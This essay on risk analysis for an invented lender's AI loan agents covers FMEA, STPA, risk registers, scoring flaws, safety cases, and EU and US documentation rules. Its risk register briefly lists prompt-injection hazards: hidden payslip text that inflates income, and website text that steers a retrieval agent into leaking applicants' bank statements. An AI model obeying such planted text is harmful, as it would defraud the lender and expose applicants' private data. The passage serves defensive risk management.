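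The first step is to list the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. At the lender, a creditworthy applicant could be denied a loan, someone could get a loan she cannot repay, or a stranger could see an applicant's bank statements. The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what can act on what, and of the information that comes back. The credit policy team sets the 40% cap, engineers write the agents' instructions, and the decider agent approves or declines applications. The lender gets feedback from complaints and repayment records.

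In the third step, the analyst asks when each action in the diagram would be unsafe. The checklist in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) covers actions that are absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of order, prolonged or stopped early. The table applies a shorter version to two of the lender's actions.

| When is the action harmful? | Declining a loan | Requesting a document |
|---|---|---|
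| When the agent takes it | The applicant's full income is within the policy | She has already sent the document |
| When the agent does not take it | A hopeless application stays open, so she doesn't look elsewhere | The second payslip is missing and nobody asks for it |
| When the timing is wrong | The letter goes out before a payslip that the lender requested arrives | The request reaches her a day before the deadline |
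| When it goes on too long or ends too soon | Not applicable to a single letter | The agent keeps asking until she gives up, or stops after the first payslip |

The fourth step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. Rismani and colleagues mention two typical causes, a controller's wrong picture of the process and a missing feedback loop. Both apply to the applicant with two jobs. The decider agent's picture of her income comes entirely from the summary, and nothing corrects it afterwards. She doesn't know which income the lender counted, and the lender never learns whether a person it refused would have repaid. The analysis therefore suggests comparing the summary with the payslips before the letter goes out and regularly reviewing a sample of refusals.

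The diagram also includes people. The credit policy team might raise the cap from 40% to 45%, and the engineers might not hear about it for two weeks. During that time, every agent would work correctly, but the lender would refuse people whom its new policy accepts. An FMEA of the three agents would probably miss this because the delayed message isn't part of any of them.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to agents. In their example, a user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a meeting. The calendar agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues, even though no attacker is involved. The researchers list what each affected person values, such as privacy for the user and timely notice for the colleagues. From these values they identify losses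 to avoid, then requirements, and finally rules that separate software can check before each tool call. These rules can forbid an action, require it, allow it without confirmation, or make the agent ask the user.

They tested the idea in a formal model, using a program that searched every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks when there were no rules. With the rules in place it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The lender could write a similar rule that blocks a refusal letter unless the summary lists as many employers as appear on the payslips. The guarantee covers only the rules that someone thought to write, and it depends on correct labels. If the software labels payslips from two employers as coming from one, the rule will allow the letter even though the summary leaves out an employer.

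STPA's main drawback is the work it takes. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios. At ten minutes per scenario, that's more than 50 hours. The method can also miss a class of harm if it isn't on the list of losses. An analyst who lists "a creditworthy applicant loses a loan" but not "applicants from some neighbourhoods lose loans more often" may never look for proxies.

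### The lender's risk register

A risk register is a maintained list of identified risks, with their causes, ratings, controls and owners. The table shows a short register for the loan workflow, with invented ratings. L is likelihood and I is impact, each rated from 1 to 5.

| No. | Risk and cause | Found with | L | I | Control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lender refuses a creditworthy applicant because the summary omits her second income | FMEA, STPA | 5 | 4 | Code compares the summary with the payslips before any refusal | Lending |
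| 2 | An applicant gets a loan he cannot repay because hidden text in his payslip file raises his income | OWASP, FINOS, Khoo and colleagues | 3 | 3 | Code compares income with bank deposits | Fraud |
| 3 | A stranger obtains applicants' bank statements because text on a website steers the retrieval agent | OWASP, FINOS, Khoo and colleagues | 2 | 5 | The agent can reach only approved sites and cannot upload files | Security |
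| 4 | An applicant loses time because the agent asks for documents she has already sent | STPA | 5 | 2 | The agent checks the file before each request | Operations |
| 5 | The lender refuses an applicant because the decider agent acts before her payslip arrives | STPA | 3 | 4 | The letter system blocks refusals while a request is open | Operations |
| 6 | People from minority neighbourhoods lose loans because the model treats an address as a sign of risk | FINOS, Khoo and colleagues | 3 | 5 | Staff remove addresses from summaries and run paired tests | Fair lending |
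| 7 | Similar applicants get different results because the provider has changed the model | FINOS | 4 | 3 | Engineers rerun a fixed set of test files every week | Engineering |
| 8 | The lender refuses people under an old cap because the policy team told the engineers late | STPA | 2 | 4 | Agents read the cap from a single policy file | Credit policy |

In this exercise, the catalogues reveal the attacks, the proxy and the change of model, while STPA reveals the problems of timing and communication. The omitted income is found by the two methods that take the analyst through this particular workflow. The results also depend on the analysts. An FMEA team that had listed "wait for requested documents" as a task would have found risk 5 as well, and a good analyst using a catalogue may notice risks that aren't in it.

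A lender with little time could reasonably start with the FINOS catalogues and then apply STPA to a single action, refusing a loan. This would cover most of the risks in this register in a fraction of the time a full analysis would take.

### What a score can hide

Many organisations rank risks by multiplying likelihood by impact. This gives risks 3 and 4 in the register the same score of 10 (2 × 5 and 5 × 2), even though risk 3 could expose every applicant's bank statements and risk 4 mostly means an annoying email.

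Multiplying likelihood by impact would make sense if both were real quantities. A 1% chance of losing $1 million and a 10% chance of losing $100,000 both mean an expected loss of $10,000. But the scores from 1 to 5 only put risks in order, so an impact of 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as an impact of 2. If the lender treated each level of impact as twice as bad as the one below and numbered the levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, risk 3 would score 32 and risk 4 would still score 10. FMEA's priority number has the same weakness, since it multiplies three such scores.

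Khoo and colleagues use separate cut-offs for impact and likelihood in their examples. The company with the research assistant acts on a risk only if its impact is at least 3 and its likelihood at least 4. This avoids the tie but creates a worse problem for the lender, because only risks 1 and 7 would pass both tests. The leak of bank statements and the discrimination by neighbourhood would be left off the list of risks that need controls, even though they have the highest possible impact. The framework lets each organisation choose its own cut-offs, and a lender would need lower ones. The lender could also keep every risk with an impact of 5, whatever its likelihood. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' TrustX, low scores on some dimensions can't offset a high score on another.

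A more basic objection from critics of scoring is that harms to people's rights can't be added up, because each person has her own rights. Faster loans for nine people, they argue, do not make up for discrimination against a tenth. By contrast, the maker of an electric heater can count burns per million hours of use and choose the design with the fewest. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. According to an analysis that Nannini and colleagues cite from the European Commission's research centre, this is unique among EU product standards of this kind and raises new problems for the bodies that assess products.

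The total number of errors can fall while one group becomes worse off. The lender in the earlier example wrongly refused 70 women and 30 men a month. Suppose a new summary format changes this to 80 women and no men. The total falls from 100 to 80, so a score based on the number of wrongful refusals improves, but women are worse off and now bear all the harm. Of 500 applicants of each sex, the lender would approve 320 women and 400 men. The ratio of the approval rates is exactly 0.80, so the four-fifths check would not flag the change either.

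Defenders of scoring reply that the lender has a limited number of engineers and must choose what to fix first. If it refuses to rate harms to rights, it will still rank them, but without recording how. The number of people harmed matters for rights too, since 100 wrongful refusals are worse than one. Safety engineers also often limit the risk to any one person, so they don't rely on totals alone.

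This is a good defence of rating risks, but not of combining them into a single total. Accepting the last point also means accepting most of what the critics want. The lender can first set limits, for example that no change may increase wrongful refusals in any group, and use scores only to decide the order of work within those limits. To do that, it has to record harms separately for each group it can identify.

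### Estimating how many risks remain

A risk register with eight entries may be complete or may contain only half of the important risks. Suppose two teams analyse the loan workflow separately. One finds 20 risks and the other finds 15. Ten risks are on both lists, so together the teams have found 25 different risks.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches, and their method, capture-recapture, also works for lists of risks. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20 risks, which suggests that its search catches about half of what is there. If its 15 risks are half of the total, the total is 30:

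N = n₁n₂ / m = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of risks that the two teams found, m is the number that both found, and N is the estimated total. By this estimate, five risks remain undiscovered.

The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently, that the workflow stayed the same, that all risks were equally easy to find, and that someone correctly matched the two lists. Matching is tricky because "summary incomplete" and "income understated" may or may not be the same risk. If two of the ten matches are wrong, the teams have found 27 different risks and the estimated total rises to 37.5, which doubles the estimated number still to find from five to about ten.

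The least realistic assumption is that all risks are equally hard to find. Suppose there are 40 risks, 20 obvious and 20 obscure, and each team has an 80% chance of finding any obvious risk and a 10% chance of finding any obscure one. On average, each team finds 18 risks, with 13 in common, so together they find 23. The formula estimates a total of about 25, which implies that about two risks are missing, when the true number is 17, nearly all of them obscure.

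Teams that start from the same catalogue make this error worse, since they find and overlook the same risks. The lists from a security team and a fair-lending team would barely overlap, so the estimate would be too high. For teams with similar training, the estimate is best read as a minimum. A large estimated number of missed risks is a good reason to keep looking, but a small number is weak evidence that the search is finished.

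### Comparing the methods, and people with AI

Rismani and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to a product that generates images from text. They interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such systems, held workshops with 15 artists who use them, and analysed three stages, from preparing the training data to an artist's use of the product.

For the data stage, FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA produced 22 unsafe actions. Twelve of the failure modes had clear social or ethical implications, although neither method was designed to find any. Both analyses found that a filter for non-English text could delete new English words, many of which come from marginalised groups. Only STPA found problems between teams. For example, the staff responsible for ethics might send their filtering requirements too late for the engineers to use, which is the same kind of risk as the lender's late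 change of policy.

The equal counts don't show that the methods are equally good. The same researcher led both analyses, so ideas could carry over between them, and the STPA covered only four of the six control actions in its diagram. None of the researchers had ten or more years of experience in safety engineering. Nobody knows how many of the 44 entries would cause harm, or what both methods missed. The study is better evidence of how long the methods take. Each analysis of one stage took the lead researcher between 10 and 12 hours, which is short enough for a lender to do both.

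Language models could further reduce the labour of a method that can generate 320 scenarios. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that they were effective at working through the checklist of unsafe actions, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* argues that automating the repetitive parts may make the analysis more consistent. But a model that fills in a checklist effectively may not find more of the real risks than experienced people do. A fair test would have people and a model follow the same workflow separately, then compare each list with the problems that later came to light.

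An AI tool for risk analysis has its own risks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and identifies hazards that include a model call that leaves no record, a report issued with unresolved errors, and a system description altered to steer the analysis. The lender could have a similar problem without anyone meaning to mislead, if an engineer's out-of-date description of the workflow omitted the one-page limit. A tool that runs on the same model as the risk agent may also overlook the same things, and so fail to identify a missing weekend job as a risk.

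The lender can limit this problem by having people write their list before they see the model's. People then contribute their own ideas, and the lender can use the two lists for a capture-recapture estimate, which would be worthless if people had copied the model's list.

### What affected people can add

Most methods leave the choice of losses to the analyst, who has probably never struggled to qualify for a loan. Rismani and colleagues drew their losses partly from the artists' workshops, whereas engineers working alone might have considered only image quality. The artists valued creativity, access for a diverse group of people and the protection of their reputations, and the researchers turned these values into losses before looking for hazards.

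The workshops had limitations that a lender could easily repeat. The artists gave their views but did not do the analysis. The organisers also invited only artists who already used image generators, so they heard nothing from those who had refused to use them. Similarly, a lender that consults its current customers will hear mostly from people it approved. It should also invite applicants it rejected and debt advisers who see many such cases.

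What the lender shows people matters as much as whom it invites. A general question about AI in lending will produce general answers about fairness and privacy. If the lender shows ten refused applicants their own summaries, someone with two jobs will immediately notice if one is missing, even if they know nothing about language models. Applicants are less likely to find risk 3 or risk 7, which depend on parts of the system they cannot see, so their input can only supplement the technical analysis.

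### When to reopen the analysis

A finished register describes the workflow as it was when the analysts examined it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own tool and advise a new assessment when an agent's capabilities, tools or context change, such as when it gains a new integration or access to more data. For the lender, a new cap, a new loan product, a different summary format or a change in who applies should also prompt a new assessment. If the lender begins to advertise to delivery drivers, for example, many more applicants will have several employers, and risk 1 will become more likely even though the software is the same.

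FINOS warns that a provider may change a model, or the hidden instructions that accompany it, without telling its customers. The lender can watch for such changes by running the same 50 test files every week and reopening the analysis if more than a set number of results change. Khoo and colleagues also recommend regular reviews, because new kinds of attack and new laws appear even when nothing changes inside the organisation.

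Engineers can reopen an STPA analysis without starting again, because each requirement traces back to a hazard and a loss. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applied STPA to three real AI systems, lists this traceability among the method's main benefits, along with the ability to account for changes over time. If the engineers extend the summary from one page to two, they can look up which risks and controls depend on its length and review only those.

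The lender should also reopen the analysis after a complaint, even one about a single loan. If an applicant shows that the lender ignored her second payslip, the lender should correct her case and search its past refusals for other files with payslips from more than one employer, because the same kind of summary probably led to those refusals too.

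## What regulators ask for and what the record contains

The invented lender's register has a line for the omitted second income, scored 5 for likelihood and 4 for impact. An outsider reading it can't tell who chose the scores, what they tested or whether the control works. Where the lender's applicants live and who built its agents determine how much more it has to write and whether anyone outside will read it. The table lists the main duties as of December 2026.

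| Rule | Who writes | What | By when | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 11 | Provider of a high-risk system | Risk management file and technical documentation | Before the system goes on the market, from 2 December 2027 | Authorities, on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Lenders, some insurers, public bodies and private firms that provide public services | Assessment of the impact on fundamental rights | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | The supervising authority receives the results |
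| GDPR, Article 35 (EU and UK) | The organisation that decides how to use the data, usually the deployer | Data protection impact assessment | Before processing starts; already in force | The regulator, on request or if a high risk remains |
| California privacy rules | Businesses above certain size limits | Privacy risk assessment | Before processing starts; by 31 December 2027 for older processing | The regulator gets a summary by 1 April 2028 and the full text on request |
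| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developer and deployer | Documentation for deployers, notices to applicants, records of compliance | From 1 January 2027; records kept for three years | Deployers, applicants, and the attorney general in an investigation |
| US Regulation B | Lender | Application, information used, refusal notice | Kept for 25 months after the notice | Examiners and courts |
| US guidance SR 26-2 | Large banks | Model inventory and documentation, but not for agents | No deadline; not binding | Bank examiners |

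### The European Union

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must update this assessment with what it learns from monitoring and take measures against the risks. It must also test the system against thresholds it set beforehand and judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall, although the Act doesn't define how much risk is acceptable.

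Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before selling the system or putting it into use. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which for an agent include the models it takes from other companies, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, signed and dated test reports, accuracy for particular groups of people, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and later changes. For example, the one-page limit on the risk agent's summary is a design choice that assumes one page can hold everything the decider agent needs. Someone might question that assumption if an engineer had to write it down.

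The provider keeps the file for ten years. Authorities can ask for it, but providers of lending and hiring systems normally check their own compliance, so no official has to read the file before the system is used on applicants.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how their use of a system could affect people's fundamental rights. A bank that uses an agent to evaluate people's creditworthiness must do this, but a private employer with a recruiting agent usually doesn't have to. The bank describes how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It then notifies the authority of the results. This is the only assessment in the table whose results routinely go to a regulator.

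Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, moved the AI Act's compliance date for credit, employment and the other uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Orrick says that a system on the EU market before the new date has to comply only if it is substantially modified afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

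That exception suits a fixed product better than an agent, because an agent's provider may swap the model, add a tool and lengthen the summary within a few months. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Applying this test requires a record of what the old version did. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

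During the delay, the GDPR still protects European applicants by requiring an assessment when an organisation evaluates people extensively by automated means and uses the results to make decisions with serious effects. The organisation must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks to people's rights and the measures to address those risks. If a high risk would remain, the organisation must consult the regulator before the processing starts.

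Providers who want more detail than Article 9 offers are waiting for a technical standard, prEN 18228. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Nannini and colleagues report that prEN 18228 was a confidential working draft in early 2026 and was planned to be finished at the end of the year. Under the draft, providers would consider how autonomous the system is and how its behaviour adapts in use. That is a sensible start, but in a report they cite, the think tank The Future Society predicted that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". As of early 2026, the European Commission's AI Office had also published no guidance specifically on agents.

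### California and Colorado

The privacy association IAPP explains that California requires a risk assessment for several kinds of processing, including using automated technology for a significant decision and using personal data to train such technology. The business describes the purpose, the data, the logic of the system, the expected benefits, the possible harm to consumers and the safeguards, and names the people who approved the assessment. *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI Cyber Audits and Risk Governance*, a law firm's summary, adds that the business must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. A three-year review cycle alone would be far too slow for an agent, so most of the protection comes from the 45-day rule.

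The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) could learn how many risk assessments a business completed without learning what any of them found. By 1 April 2028, the business must send the agency an attestation that it completed the assessments and a summary of information about them, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Skadden (2025) lists the contents of the submission as a contact, the period covered, the number of assessments, whether they dealt with the processing of personal information, the attestation and the name of the person submitting it.

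The agency's announcement doesn't support a National Law Review article's description of the filing as a copy of the assessment. The agency and the state's attorney general can demand the full assessment at any time. According to the same article, the business must keep every version for five years or for as long as the processing continues, whichever is longer.

The invented lender might not have to write a California assessment for its loan workflow. It may fall below the size limits, which according to Zweifel-Keegan include annual revenue of about $28 million or data on 100,000 consumers or households. The state's privacy law also exempts personal information that financial firms handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, including most consumers' loan applications. A large employer whose agent rejects candidates without human involvement has no such exemption.

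Colorado, by contrast, has replaced its 2024 Act, which would have required deployers to assess the impact of their systems and maintain a risk management programme. Goodwin explains that the new law drops both duties and removes exemptions for banks and credit unions. From January, developers must describe their system's intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data and known limitations, and explain how to use, monitor and review it. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the start, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave the date as 1 January.

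The law passed by the Colorado General Assembly requires deployers to keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance." Examples include version identifiers, changelogs and notes on material mitigation changes. To comply, deployers must send notices, correct data and offer human review, so a lender could keep every required record without ever checking whether applicants' incomes had been omitted.

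Colorado divides fault for unlawful discrimination between developer and deployer according to what each did, and voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's conduct. Goodwin expects this to push companies back towards the testing and internal governance that the legislature stopped requiring. A lender accused of discrimination will want to prove it tested its agents, and the best proof is a record dated before the complaint.

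Applicants will see more than the attorney general does. The August draft in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require deployers to give specific principal reasons for a refusal. If one of those reasons was an inference about the applicant, the notice would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. A lender that refused an applicant because its agent inferred from her weekend work that her income was "unstable" would have to tell her so. The Act lets lenders put this information and the federal refusal notice in a single letter.

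### US banks

The Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) in April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. According to the guidance, careful banks keep an inventory of their models, document design choices and assumptions, compare predictions with outcomes, and have models criticised by experts who are independent enough to object and senior enough to get changes made.

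Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". For anything the guidance doesn't cover, the footnote tells banks to choose controls based on their existing risk management and governance practices. So a bank whose agent consults a credit scorecard has several pages of guidance on the scorecard and two sentences on the agent that chooses the scorecard's inputs. The guidance also excludes fixed rules such as the 40% cap, so if the invented lender were a large bank, none of its loan workflow would be in scope.

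The guidance isn't binding even where it applies, so the exclusion makes less difference than it might seem. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, said the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future". Such a request would collect opinions but impose no duties.

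Examiners are already asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas, including lending, according to a Reuters report cited in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026). They also reportedly ask whether a system can access data it wasn't meant to, and whether vendors' subcontractors meet the bank's standards. The report relies on unnamed sources, but if it is right, a bank needs an inventory of its agents' actions regardless of what footnote 3 excludes. Peter Idziak, a lawyer quoted in the article, points out that AI tools also create records, such as call transcripts, that examiners did not have before.

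### Singapore and the United Kingdom

Singapore is unusual in having official guidance written for agents. In a voluntary framework published in January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before deploying it, for instance by restricting its tools. The authority also asks them to make particular people accountable, test and monitor the agent, and inform its users. Two months earlier, the country's financial regulator had proposed guidelines under which financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI, including agents, and assess how much each use matters.

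The UK has no general AI statute, but a lender there writes the data protection impact assessment described above. Larger banks that use approved internal models also follow the Bank of England's principles on model risk, which since May 2024 have called for an inventory of models, including AI models.

### When no company has the whole picture

Suppose the lender bought its agents from a software company, which built them on a third company's language model. The model provider can measure how often its model drops a fact when compressing a long file into one page. The software company chose the one-page limit. Only the lender knows that a quarter of its applicants have more than one employer. None of the three could have predicted the wrongful refusals from its own information alone.

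The AI Act is meant to move information down this chain. Nannini and colleagues explain that it regulates the model and the agent separately and gives each provider its own duties. The model provider documents the model's capabilities and limits for companies that build on it. The agent's provider writes the Article 9 and Annex IV files and gives deployers instructions that cover accuracy and known risks. The deployer follows those instructions, monitors the agent and keeps its logs for at least six months. A lender also uses the provider's information in its rights impact assessment.

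Gardhouse and colleagues argue that duties to disclose don't solve the problem of responsibility scattered over "many hands", and that agents widen the existing information gaps between model provider, system provider and deployer. The example of the omitted income supports their argument. The software company could truthfully disclose that summaries "may not contain every detail", and the lender could file that disclosure, without either noticing that the missing details might include an applicant's job.

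A lender can also become a provider without intending to. If it sets up a general office agent to judge creditworthiness, it changes the agent's purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must normally help with information and technical access, unless it clearly stated that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. In that case, the lender would have to produce a complete technical file for the authorities on an agent it didn't build, with no right to the documents it needs.

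Colorado's documentation chain also has a gap upstream. The August draft would require "midstream developers", such as a company that builds an application on outside language models and sells it to lenders, to obtain the documentation that upstream developers create under the Act and pass it on. However, an upstream developer must provide that documentation only if it marketed, configured or licensed its technology for consequential decisions, and most language models are sold for general use. The midstream company could therefore comply fully and have nothing to pass on about the model. The EU covers this case better because its documentation duty applies to general-purpose models however customers use them.

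Developers may also withhold trade secrets. The Colorado Act requires them to tell the deployer when they do. Under the draft, they would have to cite the legal authority for withholding the information and supply enough information in another form.

The October draft went further by presuming that a deployer knows where its vendors get their data. Crenshaw objects that deployers would have to name every source, including brokers that supply other brokers, and calls this infeasible for firms with complex supply chains. He is right about the brokers, because a lender cannot check who supplies them. The objection is weaker for sources that the lender's own agent consulted. The agent may visit different websites for each applicant, but the execution trace records every visit, so software can compile the list.

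When information is missing, the lender should record what it asked for, whom it asked, the date, the answer and what it did instead. SR 26-2 takes this approach to conventional models. It allows for vendors that don't reveal their code, data or method, but still calls for the bank to understand the product, test it and monitor its results. The lender can't inspect the language model, but it can run 100 files that each list two employers through the workflow and count the omissions. If it can't get the information or test for the risk, it can reduce the agent's authority.

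### A record that an outsider can check

None of these laws prescribes a single format, so a lender that operates in several places can save time by keeping one detailed record and extracting what each authority wants. The last column of the table matters most, because a record that nobody can test against the workflow shows only what the lender intended to do.

| Part of the record | What the lender writes | How an outsider can check it |
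|---|---|---|
| Scope | The three agents, the fixed rules, the letter system and the staff who handle referrals; what the analysis left out | Follow one real application from start to finish |
| Action inventory | Every action and every handoff, with the data and the people affected | Compare it with the tool requests in a sample of traces |
| Method and participants | The methods used, the hours spent, and the names and roles of those who took part | Interview a participant alone |
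| Risks found | Cause, route to harm and the people who bear it | See whether recent complaints match an entry |
| Risks rejected | The reason, and the fact on which it depends | Find out whether the fact is still true |
| Evidence | Test files, results and the version tested | Recount the stored results or repeat the test |
| Controls | What each one blocks, where it runs and since when | Submit a faulty test file and see what happens |
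| Residual risk | The expected number of people harmed, the uncertainty, and who accepted it | Compare it with a later count |
| Owner | A named person with the authority to stop the workflow | Ask what she last changed |
| Version and reopening events | Models, instructions and rules in use; the changes that would reopen the analysis | Compare the dates with the changelog |

Organisations can easily leave rejected risks out of the record because the list looks tidier without them. Suppose the lender's analysts considered whether an agent might mix one applicant's bank statements into another's file, and reasonably rejected the risk because each case started with an empty memory. Six months later, an engineer gives the agents a shared memory to save money. If the record contains the rejected risk and the fact it depended on, she can see that her change removed the reason for rejecting it.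 Otherwise, the next reviewers have to identify the risk again.

The list of participants helps an outsider judge which risks the search could have found, since a team of only security engineers will mostly find attacks.

The lender also has to keep old versions of each entry and date the new ones, because disputes are often about what the lender knew on the day it refused someone. The record needs only a case number that leads to the trace, not copies of applicants' payslips.

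Detailed entries help a regulator choose which files to check. Suppose six of the lender's 206 refusals in a month are wrong. A regulator who opens 30 refusals at random has a 38% chance of seeing none of the six. If the record shows that the mistakes occur among people with wages from more than one employer, and only 40 of the refused applicants are in that group, 30 of their files will almost certainly include at least one of the six.

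### A complete entry for the omitted income

The entry below uses invented figures for the same lender. Its likelihood scale gives a 5 to anything that happens every month.

| Field | Entry 1, version 3, 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk | The lender refuses a creditworthy applicant because the summary omits income from one of her jobs |
| Cause and route | The risk agent's instructions limit the summary to one page. The decider agent sees only the summary and compares her debt payments with the income listed there |
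| Who bears it | Applicants with more than one employer. Of 100 wrongly refused in October, 70 were women |
| How the team found it | FMEA of the task "report all verified income" and STPA of the action "decline a loan". Participants: two engineers, an underwriter, a fair-lending officer, a debt adviser |
| Evidence | All 1,000 October applications. In 250, the payslips came from two or more employers. The summary omitted at least one employer in 160 of these. The lender wrongly refused 100 of the 160, correctly refused 20 and approved 40 |
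| Rating before control | Likelihood 5, impact 4 |
| Control | Since 30 November, code counts the employers on the payslips and blocks a refusal if the summary lists fewer. Blocked cases go to staff |
| Test of control | On the October files, it blocked 94 of the 100 wrongful refusals and the 20 correct ones. It missed six because both employers used the same payroll company, whose name the code read as the employer's |
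| Cost | 114 cases a month for staff, or 38 hours at 20 minutes each |
| Residual risk | About six wrongful refusals a month, if staff correct every blocked case (not tested). Likelihood 5, impact 4 |
| Accepted by | Head of lending, until 31 January 2027, provided that every refusal letter states the income counted |
| Past cases | Staff have reopened the 100 October refusals and are searching earlier months |
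| Missing information | How often the model omits facts from one-page summaries. Asked the supplier on 12 November; no answer yet |
| Owner | Head of lending |
| Versions | Risk agent instructions 14, employer check 1.0, credit policy of 1 September. The model release is in the trace of each case |
| Rejected alternative | A two-page summary with no check, because the model could still omit a job |
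| Reopen if | The model, the summary format, the payslip software or the cap changes; an applicant complains about her income; the lender starts to advertise to a new group |

The counts of wrongful refusals are more informative than the ratings. The control cuts wrongful refusals by 94%, but the rating stays the same because six people a month still counts as "every month" and each of them loses as much as before. A reader who saw only the ratings would think the control had achieved nothing. On a different scale, the rating might have dropped to 2, and the same reader would think the problem was nearly solved.

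The check missed six of 100 cases, so its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13% (a 95% confidence interval), which would mean between two and 13 people a month. The lender designed the check after studying the October files, so new files may contain problems the lender hasn't seen. A count from December's applications would be a fairer test.

### From a register to a safety case

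A risk register lists risks one by one, and every entry can be complete without anyone having shown that the workflow is fit to refuse applicants. A safety case has to show this, using a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators have long required safety cases for hazardous industries such as nuclear power, and extended the requirement to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988.

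The author starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. The lender might claim that mistakes about income cause it to refuse no more than five creditworthy applicants in every 1,000 applications. The author then divides the claim into smaller ones that would together make it true, and attaches evidence to each.

| What has to be true | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Every refusal passes the employer check | The letter system's permission log | Nothing, if the log is complete |
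| The check stops refusals based on a missing employer | It stopped 94 of 100 | It still misses about six a month |
| Staff correct the cases it stops | None | A test with known errors |
| Other mistakes about income are rare | The risk register | A count of wrongful refusals from any cause |

The claim fails because six wrongful refusals a month is more than five. The third row is a bigger problem, because if staff overlook the missing job in a tenth of the 94 blocked cases, they wrongly refuse about nine more people a month, for a total of 15. The register entry can look finished even with a note that nobody has tested this step. In the safety case, the conclusion is unsupported without that test.

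The lender could improve the check, for example by also comparing the summary with the wages on the bank statement. It could test its reviewers, or let staff decide every application from someone with several employers. The main weakness of the method is that the lender could also raise the limit from five to 20. Whoever writes the argument wants the answer to be yes, and chooses the claim, the evidence and often the limit. A lender should therefore fix the limit before it sees the results, set one for each group as well as an overall limit, and pay someone outside the project to challenge the argument.

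A 2006 military accident shows that this danger is real. A British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The manufacturer had left more than 40% of the hazards marked as open, so the list of hazards gave a more accurate picture of the risks than the argument built on it.

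None of the laws in the table at the start of this section requires a safety case by name. Article 9 comes close by requiring the provider to judge the overall residual risk acceptable, but a single signed sentence could meet that wording. A full argument for all eight risks would be a lot of work for a small lender, and excessive for the repeated document requests in entry 4. The lender could write a safety case for refusals alone, since that is the action it lets an agent take without human approval.

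## Does documenting risks protect the people affected?

The hypothetical lender could write a useful entry on the omitted income because it had gone through 1,000 applications and counted its mistakes. A law can require such an entry, but the requirement protects people only if it leads firms to look for risks, regulators can tell a real search from a token one, and firms change their systems in response to the findings. A New York City law on hiring software has tested all three conditions.

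### Whether firms look

Many firms don't look for risks unless they are required to. Most of the financial firms surveyed by Garvey and colleagues did not monitor their AI for bias.

New York's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

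For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The students and researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell University graduates, so the results are weak evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs.

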